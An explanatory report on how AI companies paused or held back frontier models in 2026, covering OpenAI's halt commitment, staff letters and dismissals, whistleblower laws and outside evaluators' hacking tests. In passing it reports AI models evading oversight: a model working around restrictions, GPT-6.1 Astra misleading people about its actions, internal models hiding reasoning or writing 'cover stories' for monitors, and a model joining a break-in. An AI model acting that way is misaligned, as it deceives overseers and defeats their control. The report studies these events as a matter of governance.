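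The commercial pressure on OpenAI is easier to measure. Liu reported that its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI had less revenue than its main rival and was losing money quickly when it decided to pause, which makes the decision more impressive if safety was the real reason.

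Some internet users doubted the safety explanation, according to Liu. They suggested that a company could blame safety for a training run that was going badly, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. The suspicion is reasonable for the largest run in August, since OpenAI published no results from it. It is much less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to announce, shortly before it hoped to sell shares, that its new model misled people about its own actions.

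It is also unclear who made the decisions. OpenAI's five posts about the events of July to early September use "we" throughout. None of them mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee or explains what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The committee may have insisted on the pauses, or it may have heard about them afterwards. These cases show that OpenAI can pause, but they are poor evidence about whether its board can force it to.

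The biggest gap in the public record concerns decisions to go ahead. Companies often have a reason to announce a pause, because customers notice a missing product and caution may impress regulators, but they have less reason to announce that they saw a worrying result and proceeded anyway. The public learned about GPT-4o's hurried tests because people who knew about them talked to reporters. Some pauses are also hidden while they last. OpenAI described the long-running model only after restoring access to it.

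The seven known cases could therefore be most of the times a company had serious doubts, or a small fraction of them. All seven come from two companies, so they don't show that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI never held anything back. Nor does the fact that OpenAI has reported more incidents show that it is more careless. Estimating how often companies hold back when they should would require a list of every serious warning, including the ones that changed nothing.

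### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

There is a serious argument that this complied with OpenAI's promise, which requires the company to specify the controls before resuming. OpenAI listed them in the same announcement: isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and more monitoring. Once a company has written a standard, it can reasonably continue the work that meets it. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to understand Astra. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved work into the more secure environments.

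OpenAI could also argue that on 7 August it had only been unable to rule out a Critical rating, and did not confirm it until 1 September. This defence is weaker, because the company's "cannot rule out" rule would have little effect if the strictest duty began only after confirmation.

The argument that OpenAI did not comply starts with the ordinary meaning of "halt further development", which most people would take to mean that work on the model stops. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but slowing is a weaker commitment than halting.

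OpenAI's later posts also suggest that the standard was incomplete when some of the work went ahead, and that for part of August the company was still deciding what to require for its most ambitious training. The list of 7 August named types of control without saying how strong each had to be. By 18 August, some Astra workloads had resumed, but a significant number were still waiting to meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI explained that it had held back certain larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment.

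The most plausible reading is that OpenAI applied the promise to one activity at a time. It held back the large runs until it had settled a standard for them, and continued smaller work under its existing controls. The framework's wording allows this reading. The result was safer than carrying on as before, but much less than a halt.

OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing a dated standard for Critical models that states the level each control must reach, along with a record of which work continued before the standard was complete. Otherwise, a company with a list of controls ready on the day it finds a Critical model can satisfy the promise without halting any work for more than a few hours.

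## How much influence do employees have?

Employees were often the first to notice the problems that led OpenAI to hold models back in 2026. Staff using the long-running model found that it kept working around restrictions, and researchers raised the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra. A frontier company can't easily replace these employees, because few other people know how to train or test such a model, and rivals want to hire them too. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated in less than a week.

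That power depends on which employees leave. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024), yet the company kept launching models. It would have struggled to do so without the people who built them. AI may weaken the builders' position too. Anthropic found that Claude models were already writing most of the code added to its own codebase, as reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). If a company needs fewer people to make its next model, it is less affected when some of them refuse to help.

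### What staff can do

An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can act in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Action | How it may change a decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Object internally | Managers learn something they had missed, or test again | Managers can ignore the objection, and outsiders rarely hear of it |
| Report a breach of the safety framework anonymously | The company investigates, and the board may find out | The company may have kept to its rules and still be taking too much risk |
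| Sign a joint letter | Executives see how many people agree, and can't easily single one out | Organisers soften the wording to attract signatures |
| Refuse to work on the model | Work slows down | The company can give the job to someone else |
| Resign | The company loses a skilled person, often with publicity | It works once, and the person can no longer see the evidence |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for internal complaints. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a concern about how the company applies it. OpenAI published that policy in 2024 and also set up an anonymous hotline. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to protect them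 from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to the board.

These channels are most useful when a company has broken a written rule, for instance by launching a model before the required tests. They help less when an employee thinks the rule is too weak. In August, OpenAI continued some work on Astra by reading its promise in a way the wording allows. An employee who wanted all of that work to stop could have argued for it, but might have had no breach to report. The person who receives a report may also have helped make the decision being reported, as Anthropic's officer did when the company deployed a model under the 2025 policy. Both companies could help staff and outsiders judge the channels by publishing how many reports they receive each year and what they changed as a result.

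Resignations get much more attention. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and called on other staff to rethink their work. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

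Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). At Anthropic, at least, a senior researcher could endorse a very blunt warning without leaving, and could keep the access to test results that Coxon had given up.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI's abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control, especially once companies automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

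The signatories wanted the world to have the means to slow down later, but they did not ask any company to pause training or release at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The programmer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on launch day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, which leaves 18 at other companies. They included:

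- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his fellow co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist
- Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google

OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. That evening, Andrew Trask compared the still-growing list of signatories with the companies' LinkedIn headcounts. He found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and employees who didn't sign may still have agreed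 with the statement.

The senior signatories probably helped the statement in Washington, but their presence makes it poor evidence of pressure from ordinary employees. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Most signatories had no power to stop anything, but Amodei did at Anthropic. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, which is why the signatories turned to the government. A senior employee's signature also doesn't commit the company. The Next Web reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

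Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, criticised the wording because different readers could take "emerging risks" to mean this year's security incidents or human extinction. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worth accepting to get so many signatures. A demand to stop training a particular model would have put more pressure on executives, but far fewer people would have signed it, and probably no executives would have.

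Of the launch-day signatories, 267, or nearly a quarter, kept their names off the list. Some may just have wanted privacy, but it is a warning sign if employees were afraid to put their names to a request that their own bosses had signed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

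On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed the three because a thorough investigation found they had breached "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken.

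The researchers gave their account in a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and in posts online:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department had not acted. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
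- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

All three denied giving The Information the material for an article about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models.

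The most important disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing the rules that applied that summer, even if it kept the personnel files private. According to Bot Mutiny, no outsider had tested either side's account by 11 October.

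Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. These cases are too little evidence to establish a habit of retaliation, since any company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for leaking them.

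The dismissals could silence other employees whatever OpenAI's motives were. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to discuss tend to talk less to the outside experts who check the company's work. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's. According to the internal memo, OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations.

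Later that month, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three researchers had asked for clearer rules and better oversight, but their dismissal gave politicians an occasion to ask for a longer pause.

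### Anonymous warnings in November

The next warning came from anonymous sources. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Her sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

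Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another group discussed using future frontier models only internally, perhaps while giving outsiders access to narrower products for science or business. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

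OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more work on security.

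Anthropic is right that internal deployment can be dangerous. An unreleased research model that OpenAI never intended to offer to the public took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who opposes general release but accepts unlimited internal use still leaves the danger inside the company.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind. But the two companies had about 16,000 employees in July, according to Trask's LinkedIn figures, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Her article is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute inside the companies, but only weak evidence of how many employees are on each side. Its headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than her sources did, since some of them expected a solution. OpenAI's difficulty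 in monitoring Astra supports one part of the story.

### Has staff pressure changed a decision?

Staff pressure clearly succeeded in 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The following year, staff objections helped to end Google's outside council on AI ethics, so employee pressure can work against oversight bodies as well as risky projects.

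Examples from 2026 of a protest stopping a model are harder to find. Ten days after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, but it attributed the slowdown to Astra's hacking ability, and its restrictions had begun right after the Hugging Face break-in. A source told Axios that the break-in had set off a broader change of thinking at the companies, and that researchers had "a lot of real concern". OpenAI most likely slowed down because the break-in alarmed both staff and executives.

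Anthropic's case is also evidence against the signatures having led to the slowdown. The share of employees who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, yet in mid-August Anthropic still saw no need to pause, according to Axios.

Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down raises the same problem. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) noted that he published it after Hubinger's warning. But Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately. Hubinger may have affected when Amodei spoke, but there is little reason to think he changed Amodei's mind.

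The best evidence that employees have influence is that OpenAI cancelled a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons that matched its researchers' objections. But the researchers may have succeeded because they had bad test results to show, rather than because executives feared upsetting them.

Internal objection, the mildest option in the table, therefore has a better record in 2026 than resignations or open letters. This may be partly because an objection during testing concerns one model, while protests tend to concern the whole industry's direction, which no single company can easily change. This record is a reason to take the October dismissals seriously, because fear of dismissal would most discourage the ordinary objections that seem to work. To measure influence properly, a company would have to keep dated records of what it planned, who objected and what it then did, and let an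 auditor read them.

### Shares, self-selection and secrets

Many employees own shares in their company and lose money if a pause hurts its value. After Anthropic's record stock market debut in November, Amodei promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, The New Voice of Ukraine reported. Some of the business pressure may come from his own staff. Share ownership makes employees' silence hard to interpret, because they may keep quiet out of confidence in the model or out of concern for the share price. It also makes their warnings more credible, because shareholders who call for a slowdown are arguing against their own financial interest.

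Staff also choose where they work, so when worried people leave a company, those who remain may be more relaxed about risk than the field as a whole. Jan Leike and John Schulman both left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic in 2024, and Leike complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Both signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later, Leike while at Anthropic and Schulman while at a third company, Thinking Machines. Moves like theirs may partly explain why a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed. They also make a survey of one company's staff an unreliable measure of how dangerous its models are.

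However, selection doesn't always favour less worried employees. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the fact that senior people signed the July statement.

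The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to limit open debate. A detailed description of a new attack, or of a training method that makes models harder to monitor, could help someone cause harm. Leaks can also hurt safety work. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on unmonitorable designs. OpenAI is entitled to protect such information, and it could do so without leaving staff to guess by listing which facts employees must keep within a project, which they may discuss with colleagues, and which they may share with named outside evaluators. An employee who kept to the list would have a defence, and the company could point to a specific breach if someone ignored it.

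### Votes and elected representatives

Staff could also have a formal say. Anthropic already provides for a staff vote in one narrow case, when its board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for a particular seat. A vote of all employees on each release would work badly. Most would not have studied the test results, and showing dangerous details to thousands of people would make leaks far more likely. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included recruiters and salespeople, whose views matter but who have no special knowledge of what a model can do. Employees who own shares would also have a financial interest in the outcome.

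A few elected safety representatives would be more practical. Under the model law that most Australian states have adopted, workers elect health and safety representatives. Once trained, a representative can direct colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. The Australian law protects workers from hazards in their own workplace, but a dangerous AI model mostly threatens people outside the company, so an AI company would have to define which dangers to the public a representative could act on.

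At OpenAI, such a representative could see the evidence behind a launch decision and hear concerns from colleagues anonymously. The representative could then require the Safety and Security Committee to hear the case before a launch. The company could dismiss a representative only with that committee's consent. In October, this would have let Korbak, Wang and Balesni's colleagues take their concerns to someone other than the managers who had made the decision.

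Employees might still elect someone who promised not to slow anything down. The staff revolt of 2023 suggests that many at OpenAI would have chosen an ally of Altman. Choosing such a representative would matter a great deal if the representative could approve launches, but much less if they could only send a case to the board. Executives could cite an agreeable representative's silence as evidence of staff support, so the company should not treat silence as consent.

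## What protects an employee who reports to outsiders?

American whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect people who report illegality, and executives who misjudge a test result on a dangerous capability have usually broken no law. An employee who tells an official about a lawful danger may therefore have no legal protection if the company fires them for it. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public only when a government employee makes them. They name New York as the exception among the states because its law protects more than reports of illegality.

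### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After Vox published the terms in May, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises.

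In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no taking back earned pay from critics
- an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
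- a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

In July, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for tips. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that an SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, even if nobody was silenced. But that rule protects communication with a financial regulator about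 financial law, so the complaint could challenge OpenAI's contracts without giving anyone a right to warn about a dangerous model.

### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, includes whistleblower provisions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union extended its existing general Whistleblower Directive to its AI Act. In the U.S. Senate, Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties proposed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

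| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill |
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, including former workers | Employees and independent contractors, current or former |
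| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules for developers | A breach of EU law in the areas the directive covers | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or security weak enough to allow theft of advanced AI |
| Which outsiders can receive the report | The state attorney general or a federal authority | National authorities and EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress |
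| Protection for going to the press | None | Yes, under certain conditions | None |

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests a model that her company uses only internally. She believes it has crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. The executives have seen the same results and disagree in good faith, and nobody has been hurt.

### Reporting in California

SB 53 gives the researcher a good chance of protection because she doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking the law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, which is much the same scale as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The incident must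 also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Her warning fits the weapons category, and the definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. The company could still argue that the danger isn't specific, because no outsider can reach the model unless someone steals it. Courts have had less than a year to consider such arguments.

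A warning about hacking might not qualify. The definition would not cover the danger from a model that made human attackers far more effective but did not attack anything without supervision. It also would not cover the danger from a newly discovered way to break a cipher, because people could use it without a model.

SB 53 covers the researcher because of her job. It would probably not cover an engineer on a product team who noticed the same problem. This is a serious weakness, since ordinary users inside a company may see behaviour that its testers missed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

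The engineer could instead rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their own published safety frameworks, so breaking a promise in a framework can be illegal. An OpenAI engineer who reasonably believed in August 2026 that the company had broken its promise to halt work on Astra could have reported that to the state.

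Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for the employees SB 53 covers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Executives therefore can't keep the researcher's warning from the board indefinitely, although it could arrive three months late. Anonymity may not help her much if only four people ran the test.

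If an employee reports to the attorney general, the attorney general may pass her report to other officials, but SB 53 sets no deadline for investigating it or replying to her. SB 53 does not protect her if she takes the report to an outside evaluator such as METR, even though METR would understand the test results better than the attorney general would. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was fired for communicating with METR.

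If the company punishes the employee, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins.

Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because they rarely have evidence of a manager's motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of raising child safety objections to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her departure. She denies the accusation. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because her concern did not fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

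### Reporting in Europe

The EU's directive covers more people than SB 53, but it protects reports about breaches of law. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so an honest mistake about a model that stays inside the company may not breach it. The directive also covers potential breaches and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so the researcher could argue that it protects her. Her case would be stronger if the company had made the same mistake about a model it sold in Europe.

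She could send her report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office opened an encrypted, anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues describe the channel as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though two of the four authors advised on it.

An employee in San Francisco can easily send the report, but protection against dismissal comes from the national laws of EU countries, which offer little to someone with a Californian employer. A colleague employed in Dublin would have much stronger protection. If the employer punished that colleague after they reported a breach, it would have to prove that it had acted for other reasons. The colleague could also reveal a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think this necessary to expose the breach.

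The directive also meets much of the 2024 letter's request about publishing confidential information. A worker can go public after reporting to the authorities if nobody takes appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger or that the authorities would hide the evidence. An honest disagreement over test results would rarely meet these conditions for immediate disclosure, and the disclosure would still have to concern a breach of EU law.

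### The bill in Congress

Senator Grassley wrote to Altman in 2024 about restrictive agreements at OpenAI, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. He introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to adopt and improve those protections.

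If the bill became law, the researcher could take her warning to a regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. No confidentiality agreement could waive her protection, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration. If it fired her, she would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department took longer than 180 days to decide. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and compensation for her losses.

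The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would be her difficulty, because the executives did respond. They reviewed the tests and decided that the model was below the threshold. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They want Congress to delete the phrase, so that reporting the danger would be enough. The problem may be smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably believes that the response was inadequate, even if she is wrong. But besides the danger, she would have to argue about the executives' conduct, which SB 53 doesn't require.

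She might have an easier case under the bill's provision on theft. If she reasonably believed that the model's weights were badly protected, she could report that without showing that the model was over any threshold.

Other gaps affect whether people would dare to use the law:

- **Outside evaluators.** The bill covers people the developer pays. Evaluators often test a model through an unpaid partnership, so they might have no protection against the developer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access under a written agreement. They cite a warning from corporate fraud law, where narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.
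- **Shares.** Equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to figures employees reported themselves. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares an employee has yet to earn.
- **Visas.** Many researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. Back pay several years later is little comfort to someone who has had to leave the country.
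- **Fear of a contract.** The bill would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a protected report. It would not stop a company from keeping a frightening clause in its contracts. SB 53 does forbid such clauses for the employees and reports it covers.

Until Congress acts, federal law protects employees who report AI dangers only if they are also reporting another kind of wrongdoing. Anthropic's staff, for example, have been protected when reporting fraud against shareholders since the company went public in November 2026. That could cover a report that executives knowingly misled investors about a model's dangers, but executives who honestly misread a test have not committed fraud.

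Congress could also weaken protections for some employees. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described a federal draft that would override state laws on AI model development, including California's frontier safety law (SB 53), for three years. If the final version also overrode SB 53's whistleblower provisions, employees would need federal protections at least as strong to replace them.

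### What company policies add

A company can offer more protection than the law requires. It could let staff take concerns to a named outside evaluator, or promise not to take away their shares. But the company also writes the policy, investigates the complaint and decides whether to keep its promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on governance and accountability, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Three of the four indicators behind this grade concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns company structure, so the grades are only a rough guide to whistleblower protection.

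| Company | Governance and accountability grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Meta's case shows why a written policy isn't enough. The institute found its whistleblower policy to be of reasonable quality, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute recommended that the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. It graded OpenAI before the October dismissals.

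### Secrets, security and mistaken reports

Companies have good reason to worry about these laws, because a report about a dangerous model may contain training methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. A 2016 federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. The researcher is reporting a danger that may be legal, so it is unclear whether the company could sue her over trade secrets. She would reduce the risk by handing over the test scores and the executives' reasoning but leaving out how the company trained the model.

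Security is a stronger objection than commercial secrecy. Detailed results from a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and hackers can break into government computer systems too. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office must limit access to companies' risk summaries to staff who need to see them. The law sets no equally specific rule for how the attorney general handles employees' reports. California could fix this by letting an employee describe the evidence in general terms and having qualified officials inspect the details at the company.

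The researcher may also be wrong. The executives may have seen a later test that she hasn't, or know that a safeguard makes the result less worrying. All three sets of rules protect people who make reasonable mistakes, and they need to, because few people would report a danger if they had to be certain of it. A mistaken report to an official takes some time to investigate, but a mistaken newspaper story could frighten the public or sink a company's share price, and nobody can take it back. That is a good reason to set stricter conditions for going public, as the EU does, but not to rule it out when officials have ignored a serious warning.

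Employees would avoid some mistakes by getting expert advice before they report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This should help with general questions, such as whether a type of test is reliable, but it will help less when the answer depends on confidential test results.

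Sayidali and colleagues point out that the US government has operated for decades under a standard that protects reports of danger, not only of illegality. They offer this as an answer to employers who may fear a flood of complaints. Since the late 1990s, Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has protected reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. California will provide some evidence from 2027, when its attorney general must begin publishing anonymised information about employees' reports every year. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff saw few dangers or that they were afraid to report them.

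## What can outside evaluators establish?

Outside evaluators mostly learn what a company agrees to show them, because an employee who shows them a worrying test result may have no legal protection. They use the access a company gives them to test its models, review its argument that the models are safe, and investigate incidents.

| Job | Access needed | Time | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
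| Test a model | The model with its safeguards off, and preferably its chain of thought | Days or weeks, once the test exists | That a model can do something; much less about what it can't do |
| Review a safety argument | The company's full internal report, and preferably the data behind it | Weeks | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Investigate an incident | Complete records of what the model did, the staff involved, and preferably the model | Weeks or months | What happened, and some of the reasons |

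### Testing a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Taking over a range is harder than exploiting a single flaw because the model has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. AISI built a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

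That network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a well-protected company, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that both OpenAI models did original security research and took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

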